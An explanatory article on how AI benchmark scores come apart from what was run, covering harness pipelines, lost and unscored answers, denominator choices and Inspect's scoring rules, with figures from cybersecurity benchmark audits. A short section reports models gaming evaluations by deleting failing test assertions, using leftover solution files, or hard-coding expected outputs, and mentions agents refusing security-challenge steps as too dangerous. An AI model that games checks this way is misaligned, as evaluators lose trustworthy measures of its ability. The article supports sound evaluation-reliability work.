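# Unscored outputs and unobserved computation in AI evaluation: how reported results come apart from what was run

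## What happens between a model's output and the reported score

In an AI evaluation, software gives a model a set of tasks, judges the responses and combines the judgements into a score, usually a percentage. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Anyone who relies on a score assumes that the model did the work and that something checked it, but either assumption can be false even when the score looks ordinary. An *unscored output* is a model response that was never judged. *Unobserved computation* is work that a result presupposes but that nothing in the evaluation confirms, such as the calculation behind a correct-looking answer or the full execution of a program whose speed is reported.

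The evaluation harness, or *harness*, is the software that runs the test. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the benchmark, which defines the tasks, the reference answers and the metric. The harness calls the model, handles errors, collects the results and reports them. They argue that even a sound metric gives unreliable results when the software running it is fragile.

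An *item* is one task or question in a benchmark. The term is "test item" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of public AI institutes, and "sample" in Inspect, the harness that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains.

### One item, from dataset to percentage

Suppose the correct option for question 37 of an invented 100-question multiple-choice chemistry test is C. The dataset holds the question, the four options and the answer key. The harness inserts the question into a prompt template, which adds instructions. Harnesses already differ at this step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the templates that popular harnesses use for one science test and found that some require a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter, while another only asks the model to think step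 by step.

The harness sends the model the prompt, along with settings for how much randomness to allow, how many tokens (fragments of words) the model may produce, and which character sequences end the text early. The model returns its output, which in this example is a few paragraphs of reasoning and the line "Answer: C". This stage is much longer for an agent, a system that acts through tools in repeated steps. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result feeds into the next step until the agent submits something or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

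An *extractor* looks for the final answer in the model's paragraphs of reasoning so that a program can compare it with the key, here the letter C. It often uses a regular expression, a search pattern such as "the word Answer, a colon, one letter". The *scorer* compares what the extractor found with the key and returns a *verdict*, the judgement on that one item, which here is "correct". For a programming task, the scorer runs the submitted code against tests. For a free-form explanation, it may be a *grader*, a second language model that checks the output against a reference answer or a list of criteria. (Many authors call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and some use "grader" for any scorer.) At the end, the harness averages the verdicts and prints a score such as 75%.

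Suppose the model had ended its answer to question 37 with "so the third option is right". The answer is correct, but the extractor finds no letter. One harness will mark it incorrect, and another will leave the verdict blank. UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, a documentation page for Inspect, shows an example in which the scorer marked some questions wrong after the extractor found no answer. The page advises users to open each one, because the text may contain the right answer in an unexpected format. The comparison after extraction can also go wrong, for instance if a scorer treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers.

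### The pipeline as a formula

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks from September 2026, write the whole sequence as functions nested inside one another:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

It reads from the inside outwards. D is the dataset. P is the prompt specification, which turns the dataset into prompts. I is the inference procedure, i.e. generation: it takes the model m and the prompts and returns outputs. E is extraction and scoring, which turns outputs into verdicts. A is the aggregation rule, which turns verdicts into the reported score S. (In the original every letter except m carries a subscript b, since each benchmark b has its own version of each stage.)

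The audit breaks the stages after the dataset into nine settings. The prompt template and the chat formatting belong to P. The method of picking each next token, the maximum number of new tokens and the stop sequences belong to I. The extraction rule, the scoring rule and the denominator policy, which sets the number to divide by, belong to E. The aggregation rule is A. The model appears in the formula once, and evaluators choose everything around it, so S can change while m stays the same. The audit found recurring failures of this sort at all five stages. An evaluator who has kept the raw outputs can change E or A and recompute the score from the same text, but changing P or I requires new outputs.

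The notation assumes that every function returns something usable for every item, but real software often breaks this assumption. A connection may drop, so that I returns nothing for question 12, or the extractor may return nothing for question 37. Then A averages over fewer items than D contains, or over a list with zeros filled in for the missing results. S is a percentage in either case, so it doesn't show that anything was missing.

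### Four counts behind one percentage

In a sound run each planned item ends in exactly one of four groups:

items planned = scored + unscored + errored + never started

A scored item has a verdict. An unscored item has an output but no verdict, because the extractor found nothing, the grader returned an unreadable reply or the scorer crashed. An errored item hit a fault, such as a refused connection, before its output was complete. An item that never started was planned, but the run ended before reaching it. Many tests attempt each item several times. NAAIMES calls these attempts trials, and the identity then counts trials instead of items, so 100 items with four trials each make 400 entries to account for.

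The table gives three invented runs of the chemistry test. All three end in the same headline.

| Run | Planned | Scored | Correct | Unscored | Errored | Never started | Division | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 / 100 | 75% |
| Y | 100 | 80 | 60 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Z | 100 | 80 | 75 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 75 / 100 | 75% |

Runs Y and Z both report 75%, but run Y divides by the outputs that the harness could score (*correct-over-valid*) and run Z by all the items attempted (*correct-over-total*). Both have a *coverage*, the share of planned items with a verdict, of 80%. If the harness had obtained verdicts on the missing 20 items, run Y could have scored anywhere from 60% to 80%, and run Z anywhere from 75% to 95%. The two models may therefore be far apart in ability despite their identical reported scores.

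Existing tools record some of these counts, under names that need careful reading. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for Inspect's logs, lists total_samples, the planned number; completed_samples, those that finished without error; and, for each scorer, scored_samples and unscored_samples. An item can have a score from one scorer and not another, so the identity has to hold for each scorer separately. Subtracting completed_samples from total_samples gives a single count of items that errored and items that never started. Separating the two requires each sample's error field or a further count, logged_samples, which covers runs that an operator ended early with items still in the queue. Without that count, the page explains, the program that decides what to run again would treat such a run as complete. Inspect can also score a sample that hit an error, which would put one item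 in two groups. A sensible rule is to count it as scored and record the error alongside the score.

Letta's *Understanding results*, the documentation for another evaluation tool, defines its counts differently. Its "total" includes every sample, but "total_attempted" leaves out any sample that fails during execution or grading. If a model writes a full answer and the grading step then fails, the sample does not count as attempted.

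Faults at this stage tend to be hard to notice. In ordinary software testing, a broken component usually produces a failed test, but an evaluation produces an average, and Zhao and colleagues observe that a fault in the infrastructure can then appear as a small shift in the score. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on profiling models for particular applications, requires the harness to report a metric it cannot compute as an error, never as zero. Its system once recorded a network outage as a batch of failures, and it now records the affected units of work as inconclusive.

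### Three different faults

The bookkeeping identity detects only one of the three kinds of fault, an output without a verdict. If the harness keeps the four counts, these outputs appear in the unscored column. With the other two kinds, every item has a verdict and the columns add up, so the identity doesn't reveal the fault.

An item can be recorded as passed even though its check never ran. For example, a harness that records a pass whenever its list of failed tests is empty would also record a pass if the tests never started. The model can also skip a step. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes runs in which agents extracting values from datasheets gave the right value but never called the tool that navigates the document, or found the value but skipped the cross-check. A scorer that looks only at the value passes both kinds of run. The omission is visible only in the record of tool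 calls, which makes it a case of unobserved computation.

In the remaining kind of fault, the check runs but its result does not depend on the work. For example, a scorer that accepts any non-empty text gives a correct answer and an irrelevant one the same verdict. Timing code can have a similar fault. A graphics processor (GPU) works through its jobs while the main program carries on, so a clock that stops as soon as the program has handed over a job measures only the handover. To time the job itself, the code must wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock, a step called synchronisation. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe a related fault, which they call a silent no-op, in studies that edit benchmark questions to see whether scores change. The edit goes into a field that the scorer's prompt builder does not read, so the scorer receives the original text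 and the model appears stable.

Evaluators can find missing verdicts by comparing the number of outputs with the number of verdicts. To tell whether a check ran, they can look for positive evidence, such as a log entry from the check itself. To tell whether a verdict ignores the work, they can change the work, e.g. by submitting an empty answer, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Which way the error goes

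Such faults can lower a model's score, as when the harness loses a correct answer, or raise it, as when the harness drops a wrong answer from the count. Readers therefore can't treat every score as an upper limit.

A little algebra shows what decides the matter. Let k be the coverage, p the share of correct answers among the scored items, and q the share that the model would have had correct among the missing ones. A complete run would have given kp + (1 − k)q. A harness that leaves the missing items out reports p, so its error is

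p − [kp + (1 − k)q] = (1 − k)(p − q).

The score is too high if the model would have done worse on the missing items than on the others, and too low if it would have done better. It is right only if p = q, which is often doubtful because hard questions tend to need long outputs, and long outputs run into token limits and timeouts more often. A harness that counts missing items as wrong reports kp instead. Its error is −(1 − k)q, which is never positive. This is reassuring in a test where the main concern is an inflated score.

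A failure that takes a few points off a model's score on a chemistry test can hide a danger in a safety test. Evaluators of dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, are reassured by a low score, and losing a correct answer lowers the score. Tests of harmful behaviour have the same problem. If the connection fails and the model returns nothing, a scorer that searches for harmful content will call the empty text safe.

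Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They ran a benchmark of security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string, and the scores were lower than they had expected. In low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. The verdicts were accurate, since the agents had not found the string, but they were poor evidence that the agents *could not* find it. Only the logs, which record messages, tool calls and errors, could show the difference.

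Checks that never ran and verdicts that ignore the work mostly inflate results, because the default is usually a pass or a fast time. A broken scorer can also reject everything, but people notice a score of zero.

### Accident and exploitation

The faults above don involve cheating. They can come from a stray character in a search pattern or an overloaded server. NAAIMES lists a separate problem, models that use loopholes in the implementation to score highly without solving the task. Its examples include searching for the benchmark's answers online, removing test assertions that fail and finding solution files left in the testing environment. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction in their catalogue of threats. They classify an agent rewriting the evaluation code as manipulation of the infrastructure, and missing tools and overly strict scoring rules as barriers and artifacts of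 the test.

Accidental errors and exploits may involve the same faulty check and need the same repair. An accidental error affects whichever items trigger it, whereas a model that exploits the fault searches for it, perhaps on exactly the items it cannot solve. The inflation from exploits can therefore grow with the number of attempts and the model's skill. Kirgis and colleagues expect more capable agents to find more creative shortcuts. An exploit is also a finding about the model, since a model that edits its own tests during an evaluation might do so in use.

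Accidents can be distinguished from exploitation without a theory of what the model intended. It is an accident if a response is cut off at the token limit and a lax scorer accepts the empty remainder. It is exploitation if the transcript shows the model opening the test file and then writing a program that returns the expected values without computing them. Other cases fall in between, such as when a model skips a resource-intensive step that the instructions didn't clearly require, and some of these can't be decided from the transcript. Without a stored transcript, even the clear cases look the same, because both appear as passes in the results table.

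## Answers that are lost before they are scored

A harness can lose a correct answer that the model has written, or it can stop the model from writing one. Most harnesses mark both cases incorrect, so the loss looks like a lack of ability. Berriche and colleagues, whose pipeline formula appears above, measured such losses in their cybersecurity audit. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks with a total of 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. Two of the models are proprietary, four are general open-weight models, and four are specialised for security work.

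The auditors identified 15 failure modes, which are recurring features of the procedure that can change a score without any change in the model's ability. They checked all eight benchmarks for each failure mode and found 34 cases among the 120 combinations. The documentation often would not have helped anyone avoid them. Of the 72 settings, nine for each benchmark, the documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the released materials on 8 more. None of the benchmarks documented its stop sequences.

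To measure the effect of a fault, the auditors re-scored stored outputs where they could, and generated new ones where the fault lay in the prompt or the generation settings. Re-scoring leaves the text unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the new scoring rule. Comparisons with new outputs are less reliable because a provider may have changed a hosted model without changing its name, even if the settings are identical. In a few cases the auditors could not isolate the effect of the fault, so they compared the affected model with the median of its unaffected peers. This is the weakest of the three methods because it assumes that the model would otherwise have performed like the others.

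### Requests that fail

When the harness sends a prompt to a server, the server may return an error message instead of a model's output. A good log of this failure shows an error code, no generated tokens and no verdict. If the harness saves the error message in the field meant for the output, the later stages treat it as an answer.

This happened on SecEval, a benchmark of 2,189 multiple-choice questions. Its code limits each answer to five tokens, which is enough for a few letters. The auditors ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16 tokens, so every request returned an HTTP 400 (invalid request) error with a message explaining the minimum. The harness stored these messages as responses, and the extractor took letters from A to D out of their wording. Some of these letters matched the answer key, which produced a score of 0.3%, or six or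 seven questions. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

The harness counted all 2,189 items as scored when it should have counted them as errored. Opening a single stored response would have revealed the fault. The score itself was also suspicious, because guessing one letter at random on every SecEval question would get about 14% overall. Those correct guesses would all come from the 1,262 questions with one correct option, since the other 927 have several.

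### Outputs that end too early

A model normally stops when it produces an end marker. The server can also cut it off at the token limit or when a stop sequence appears in the text.

A token limit cuts off any output that would exceed it. Models tend to reason first and answer last, so the answer is lost. The log shows a token count equal to the limit, and most services also return a code indicating that the output was cut off. This probably happened on SecEval to GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, because SecEval's five-token limit leaves no room for reasoning. The server running GPT-OSS accepted the limit, and the model scored 0.4%, compared with 72.6% under the audit's standard settings. Those settings differ in other ways too, and the auditors did not isolate the cause.

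Evaluators use stop sequences to keep a model from generating more text after its answer. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, ends generation at the first newline. This works for a model that writes "C" and then a newline. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, writes reasoning that contains a newline before it answers. The server therefore ended every response inside the reasoning, the harness received an empty string, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks. After the repair, it averaged 85.9%, with individual tasks between 81.4% and 90.1%.

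The auditors repaired the run by removing the stop sequence, raising the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and stripping out the reasoning before extracting answers. One passage of their paper describes the stop sequence as the only difference between the two runs, but according to their list of settings, they tested it together with the token limit. The stop sequence is enough to explain the zero, since the output ended at the newline whatever the limit was. The gain of 85.9 points, however, can be attributed only to the three changes together, because with a limit of 100 tokens the model might still have run out of room on many questions even without the stop sequence.

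This fault affected one model in ten, which may be why it remained in a released benchmark. It is also hard to spot in the log, because some services return the same code whether the model reached a stop sequence or ended naturally. An evaluator then sees an empty response marked as a normal completion.

A faulty prompt can produce the same pattern. The prompt for CyberMetric, another of the eight benchmarks, instructs the model to always return its answer in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Foundation-Sec, one of the specialised models, returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions, and Primus-Nemotron, another specialised model, returned nothing on 401. Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, and Primus-Merged continued writing the instruction on 343. None of the rejected responses contained an answer, so no extractor could have found one. When the auditors replaced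 the placeholder with a clear instruction, all four models gave valid answers. Foundation-Sec went from 1.0% to 85.2%, although the second figure comes from the standard settings, which changed more than the prompt.

### Answers that the extractor misses

An extractor can receive a complete response and still return nothing. If the harness saved the response, the log contains the full text beside an empty field for the extracted answer. If it saved only the extracted answer, the log has just the empty field, and nobody can tell whether the extractor failed or the model wrote nothing.

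A missing underscore can make an extractor miss every answer, as Garware and Zisad (2026) show in *When the Ruler is Broken*. They retrained OpenSOC-AI, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that labels security log entries with a threat type and a severity, and scored the same 50 outputs with two parsers (their word for extractors). The training template calls the first field "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". The strict parser ignored capitalisation but required the underscore, so it found no threat type in any output. It raised no error and gave the model 0%. A more tolerant parser gave it 76% (38 of 50).

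The severity field served as a control. Its name is a single word, so both parsers found it, and both gave 58%. The outputs were therefore intact. When one field in a log falls to zero while a neighbouring field stays steady, there is good reason to suspect the extractor.

The missing underscore explains the 0%, but it may not explain all 76 points of the gap. The tolerant parser also merged detailed labels into broad categories, such as "SQL injection - union" into "SQL INJECTION", and some answers may have needed that step to match the key. Applying the two changes separately would show how much each contributed. The cause of the 12 remaining errors is also uncertain. All four answers were wrong in each of three categories (reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing), while the other ten categories had no errors. Garware and Zisad plausibly attribute this to the similarity of the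 log entries, but a mistake in mapping category names would also produce an all-or-nothing pattern, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which is the cause.

It is also unclear how typical the strict parser is. OpenSOC-AI reported 68% using the pipeline this parser is meant to reproduce, so either the retrained model formats its answers differently or the reproduction isn't exact.

RedSage-Bench allows a larger comparison because its code applies three rules to each response, with none marked as official. Exact match accepts only the answer itself, prefix match accepts a response that begins with it, and the third searches the text with a pattern. Berriche and colleagues report the following scores, in percent, for five of their ten models. The scores in each row come from the same responses.

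| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then continues in prose, which exact match rejects. RedSage-Qwen3 comes from the same research team as the benchmark, but it scores 75 points lower with exact match than with prefix match. The two methods differ by less than two points for six of the ten models, while the other four score between 24 and 80 points lower with exact match. An evaluator who tests an extractor on one or two models that answer in the expected format would probably find nothing wrong with it.

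None of the three rules gives GPT-OSS more than 25.5%, but it scored between 80.5% and 90.2% on the five tasks when the auditors generated new outputs with their standard settings. Most of its answers were apparently never in the stored text. When the auditors standardised all eight pipelines, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. New prompts and generation settings reordered the models more than a new extractor did on five of the eight benchmarks. Stored outputs are therefore essential for finding lost answers, but recovering those answers often requires running the model again.

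Extractors can also give different results because they search different parts of the output. In one CTI-Bench task, the model rates the severity of a software vulnerability as a coded string called a CVSS vector. The prompt requires the vector on the final line, but the released extractor takes the last one anywhere in the output. The extractor for a similar task in AthenaBench reads only the final line. The auditors applied both rules to the CTI-Bench outputs. Among the 7,142 outputs in which at least one rule found a vector, the results differed for 30.4% overall and for 96.5% of those from the model Primus-Merged. In one example, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then continued with unrelated text, so the CTI-Bench rule scored the output as correct while the AthenaBench rule found no vector.

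Lost answers are hardest to notice when the extractor returns the wrong string. On the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options or gave an explanation instead of choosing, including on 950 of the 1,072 questions in one task. The extractor took the first option letter in the response, which is always A when the response repeats the list. The auditors had reconstructed this extractor because SECURE's developers released none. These items all have an extracted answer and a verdict, so counting missing verdicts doesn't reveal them. An evaluator can find them by running a second extractor on the same responses and reading those where the two disagree.

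### What became of 1,440 responses

The examples so far each show one way of losing an answer. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a full account of how answers were lost on a single task. They study vision-language models (which take images as well as text) as judges. To check basic perception, they showed each of ten models 144 frames from a simple grid game and asked for a description in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

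| Outcome | Responses | Share | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON as requested | 897 | 62.3% | |
| Readable after fixed repairs | 269 | 18.7% | |
| Unreadable | 121 | 8.4% | Gemini 3 Flash (114) |
| Cut off | 72 | 5.0% | Kimi K2.5 (all) |
| Request failed | 81 | 5.6% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (all) |
| Missing | 0 | 0% | |

The fixed repairs could extract the JSON from surrounding text, correct its syntax and standardise field names, but they could not change the content. The last three kinds of loss come to 274 responses, or 19%, and three models account for all but seven of them. The overall rate of 19% describes none of the ten models well, because Kimi K2.5 lost half its responses, Gemini 3 Flash lost 79%, and five models lost none.

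Zhang and colleagues gave every lost response a score of zero. They then reran Gemini 3 Flash after changing how its outputs were generated and routed. The share of readable responses rose from 0.208 to 0.993, and the share of frames described almost completely (a score of at least 0.90 out of 1) rose from 0.090 to 0.451. GPT-5.4, which had lost no responses, led the original table with 0.111, so Gemini would have ranked first with about four times that rate. The paper reports the new run separately, without changing the original scores. It gives the number of items in the new run as 114, which is also the number of originally unreadable responses, but the rates fit only the full 144 (30 of 144 is 0.208).

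Because these are new outputs, some of the gain could be chance variation between runs, but it can't be much, given how many more responses the code could read. The lost descriptions seem to have been about as good as the ones the code could read at first. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.807 on the 30 responses that were readable before the repair and 0.788 on all frames after it. Nothing similar is known about Kimi K2.5, which may have reached its output limit on the frames that were hardest for it.

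### When the format is part of the task

One could object that many of these answers weren't lost, because the model didn't use the format the instructions asked for, and a model that can't follow instructions should get a lower score.

The objection is sound when another program will read the output. A security team may feed a model's labels straight into its alert system, where even an accurate label is useless if the system can't read it. If a team deployed OpenSOC-AI with the strict parser, 0% would fairly describe the threat labels that reached its analysts. It would still be a poor measure of whether the model recognises threats, since an engineer could quickly fix the parser. The objection also holds for tests of instruction-following, where the evaluator wants to measure whether the model follows the format.

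Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks treats format as part of what it measures. A benchmark that does measure format should state this in its documentation and explain how it handles malformed answers. The prompt has to specify the exact format unambiguously, and the extractor has to enforce it. CTI-Bench doesn't enforce its format, since it asks for the answer on a final line but accepts one anywhere. Publishing both the share of responses in the required format and the share with the right content also helps readers tell whether a model got the answer wrong or only the format, as when it writes "Threat Type".

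The objection does not apply to some of the losses. GPT-5.4 never received SecEval's questions, and the server cut Qwen3.6 off before it could answer in any format. Gemma-4's "ANSWER: X", if anything, follows the instruction too literally.

A more tolerant extractor can also make mistakes, by crediting an answer the model never settled on. In one response from the audit, Llama-3.3 named the correct category of weakness early on, contradicted itself repeatedly and never gave a final choice. An extractor that accepts any matching label could have marked this correct. The auditors' standard pipeline instead used GPT-5.4, instructed to report only what the model had stated and to repair nothing, and it recorded no answer. On multiple-choice tasks, the pipeline's verdicts differed from those of an ordinary pattern-based extractor in 50,456 of 414,520 cases, about 12%. Human reviewers agreed with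 GPT-5.4 on all 80 decisions in a random sample. It was also right on 113 of 120 cases that the auditors chose for their difficulty. Its seven errors included crediting answers the model had not committed to and missing answers that were there.

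## How outputs without a score are counted

When an output has no verdict, the evaluator has to decide whether the item still belongs in the denominator. Let c be the number of correct answers, v the number of outputs with a verdict (v for valid) and n the number of items attempted. Correct-over-valid, as defined earlier, is then c/v, and correct-over-total is c/n. Dividing one by the other gives

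(c/v) / (c/n) = n/v.

This ratio is the *inflation factor*. If the run attempted every planned item, it equals 1 divided by the coverage. At a coverage of 80%, correct-over-valid is 1.25 times correct-over-total, and at 50% it is twice as high, however good or bad the model is.

Suppose a model attempts 200 items and gets 120 right and 50 wrong, while 30 outputs remain unscored. Correct-over-valid is 120/170, or 70.6%, and correct-over-total is 120/200, or 60%. The inflation factor is 200/170, about 1.18. Scoring the remaining outputs would add between 0 and 30 correct answers, so the full result lies between 60% and 75%. In general, if c of the v scored outputs are correct and there are n outputs in total, the full result lies between c/n and (c + n − v)/n. The difference between these bounds is the share of outputs that are unscored.

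Correct-over-valid would equal the full result if about 21 of the 30 missing outputs were correct, and correct-over-total would equal it if none were. The word "inflation" is a little misleading, because the factor measures how far correct-over-valid lies above correct-over-total, which may itself be far too low. The bounds cover every possible result on the missing outputs, but not the chance variation from testing a model on these 200 items instead of another 200.

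### When the ranking reverses

The choice matters more when evaluators compare models with different coverage. Take two invented models on the same 200 items:

| Model | Correct | Valid | Correct-over-valid | Correct-over-total | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 80% | 40% | 40% to 90% |
| B | 140 | 200 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A leads by 10 points on correct-over-valid and trails by 30 on correct-over-total. Correct-over-total is correct-over-valid multiplied by coverage, so two models with equal coverage rank the same under both rules. The ranking reverses when the leader's advantage in correct-over-valid, as a ratio, is smaller than its disadvantage in coverage. Here the advantage is 80/70, or about 1.14, and the disadvantage is 2.

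Neither percentage shows which model is better. Model A would tie if 60 of its 100 unscored outputs were correct. That is quite possible, since 80% of its scored outputs were correct, unless the unscored outputs belong to the hardest questions. Reading a random sample of the unscored outputs would be more informative than debating which denominator to use.

### Two readable answers in a thousand

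One task in CTI-Bench gives the model a description of a software vulnerability and asks for the code of the underlying weakness in a public catalogue called CWE. The benchmark's released scoring rule leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator. When Berriche and colleagues ran Gemma-4 on the 1,000 questions for their cybersecurity audit, the extractor found a CWE code in only two outputs. Both codes were correct, so the rule gave Gemma-4 a score of 100.0%. Correct-over-total is 0.2%, and the inflation factor is 500. (The 100.0% comes from the audit's own run. It isn't a claim that CTI-Bench's developers made about Gemma-4.)

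Another 945 outputs contained text but no code, and in one example Gemma-4 repeated the same number over and over. The bounds on the score run from 0.2% to 100%, so the run shows almost nothing about whether the model can do the task. On new outputs generated under the audit's standard settings, the model scored 70.9%.

The 100.0% is even more misleading when compared with a score from another benchmark. Gemma-4 got 9.5% on SecEval, which divides by all questions, so the model seems about 90 points better at finding the cause of a vulnerability than at answering general security questions. Dividing by all questions on both benchmarks gives 0.2% and 9.5%, which reverses the order. With the standard settings, the scores are 70.9% and 78.3%.

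The auditors list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two denominators give scores more than five points apart on the same stored outputs. The table below shows six of them, and its last column gives the score from new outputs under the standard settings. All figures are percentages. The CWET task consists of multiple-choice questions about software weaknesses.

| Model | Task | Correct-over-valid | Correct-over-total | New outputs |
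|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron | SECURE, CWET | 100.0 | 9.4 | 94.1 |
| Foundation-Sec | SECURE, CWET | 82.8 | 43.4 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-4 | SECURE, CWET | 42.9 | 0.6 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.3 | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 66.1 | 24.7 | 65.6 |
| Foundation-Sec | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 32.9 | 27.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-4 | CTI-Bench, CWE codes | 100.0 | 0.2 | 70.9 |

The choice of denominator reverses some real rankings. On CWET, Primus-Nemotron is 17 points ahead of Foundation-Sec under correct-over-valid and 34 points behind it under correct-over-total. Llama-3.3 and Foundation-Sec also change places on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice task. With the new outputs, both pairs return to the order they had under correct-over-valid.

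In all 19 combinations, not only the rows shown here, the score from new outputs is closer to correct-over-valid than to correct-over-total, and in 12 of them it is within seven points of correct-over-valid. Correct-over-total is lower than the new score every time. For these benchmarks, dividing by valid outputs, though much criticised, gave a better estimate of what a model could do once the procedure worked.

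This result may not generalise. The models lost answers mostly because of formatting, which has little to do with a question's difficulty, rather than timeouts on hard questions. The standard settings also changed the prompts and the extractor, so the last column reflects more than the missing answers. Correct-over-valid was sometimes badly wrong. Gemma-4's 42.9% on CWET is consistent with six correct answers out of 14 readable ones, which is too few for a useful estimate. When coverage is that low, neither score is worth reporting without the counts.

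### Scores that are not percentages correct

The inflation factor applies only when the score is a count of correct answers divided by something. On AthenaBench's severity-rating task, the score depends on how far the model's ratings, on a scale up to 10, are from the official ones. If MAD is the mean absolute deviation, i.e. the average distance between the two, the score is

100 × max(0, 1 − MAD/7.7).

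The released code drops every output from which it can't read a rating, which affects nine of the ten models in the audit. Berriche and colleagues put those outputs back, gave each the maximum deviation of 10 and recomputed the scores. Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4 to 0.0, and the median fall across the affected models was 55.9 points.

Some of that fall comes from the size of the penalty. The formula divides by 7.7, so an output with a deviation of 10 contributes 1 − 10/7.7, or about −30 points, and lowers the average more than a zero would. If a model scores 80 on the ratings the code can read but gives unreadable answers half the time, counting those answers as zero would give it 40, while the audit's rule gives it 25. A model as accurate as Gemma-4 on its readable answers would score zero if about three quarters of its outputs were unreadable. Dropping an output and giving it the worst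 possible rating both assume a value that nobody measured. The correction is in the right direction, but the 55.9 points depend on the audit's choice of value, and an evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently.

### Verdicts, errors and unscored results in Inspect

The examples so far treat all missing verdicts alike. In UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a documentation page for Inspect, the treatment depends on why the verdict is missing. A scorer can finish with an item in three main ways. It can return a verdict, which counts in the denominator. It can raise an error, for example because the scoring code crashed, in which case Inspect stores the error and the item has no score from that scorer. Or it can finish normally but report that it reached no verdict. Inspect stores this unscored result as NaN ("not a number") and leaves it out of the average.

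The page gives an example with four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scorer crashes on the third, and on the fourth the scorer can't extract a verdict from a grader's reply. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, with two scored items and one unscored. The error appears only in the record of the third item. Inspect gets this far only if an operator has set it to continue after errors, because by default the first error stops the run.

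The score_on_error setting changes the result by making the scorer judge whatever the model had finished when an error interrupted its work on the task. If the third item had failed in this way and the partial work was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3, while correct-over-total for the same four items is 1/4. Scoring partial work makes sense if the connection drops after an agent has written most of a program, since the program may pass its tests. It makes less sense if the connection drops before the agent has done anything, because the model then gets a zero for a network fault.

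### Whose output could not be read

Inspect treats model failures differently from grader failures. If the model's answer doesn't fit the required pattern, Inspect's extraction scorers mark it "incorrect" and the item stays in the denominator. If the grader's reply is unreadable, Inspect leaves the item unscored and drops it from the denominator. UK AISI describes a grader as part of the measuring instrument, so its failure is not evidence about the model. Berriche and colleagues follow nearly the same rule in their own harness, which counts unreadable and empty answers as wrong but excludes items when the request to the grader fails.

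The accuracy Inspect reports can differ by many points depending on whether the model's answers or the grader's verdicts are unreadable. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 have an unreadable answer or verdict. If the model's answers are unreadable, Inspect counts those items as wrong and reports 60/100, or 60%. If the grader's verdicts are unreadable, Inspect leaves those items out and reports 60/80, or 75%.

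The rule is sensible, but applying it fairly requires knowing why an output has no score, and the text alone may not show this. When RedSage-Bench's stop sequence cut off Qwen3.6 before it could answer, the harness received an empty string. Inspect labels empty outputs "no_response" and attributes them to the model. That label would have described the output correctly but attributed the failure to Qwen3.6, when the cause was a setting the evaluator chose. Similarly, a scorer that requires an underscore the model left out will report an invalid format and give the model a zero. UK AISI advises evaluators to use extraction rules that match the format in the prompt, which prevents some of these cases.

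Leaving out failed grades can bias the average score unless graders fail at random. A grader may well fail more often on long or confused answers, which are probably wrong more often than the others, and the average would then be too high. Inspect's built-in graders each make only one request, even if the reply is unreadable, so it's worth checking the number of failed grades before relying on the average.

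The count of unscored items can miss some of them. If a scorer returns nothing, it leaves no score entry and adds nothing to the unscored count. The count can also miss unscored attempts when a model attempts an item more than once, because Inspect by default averages the attempts (which it calls epochs) before it counts scored and unscored items. If the first attempt is correct and the second goes unscored, the item's average is 1.0, and Inspect counts one scored item and no unscored ones.

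An evaluator could therefore run 100 items twice, get no verdict on one of the two attempts at each item, and still see 100% coverage. The same averaging turns the label for "no answer" into a zero, so a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer. The log keeps the original result of each attempt, so anyone who has it can still calculate the share of attempts that have a verdict.

### How retries can select for success

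A harness can rerun an item after an error rather than leave its result missing. Inspect's retry_on_error setting can rerun the whole item, including the model's work, but an unscored result doesn't trigger a retry.

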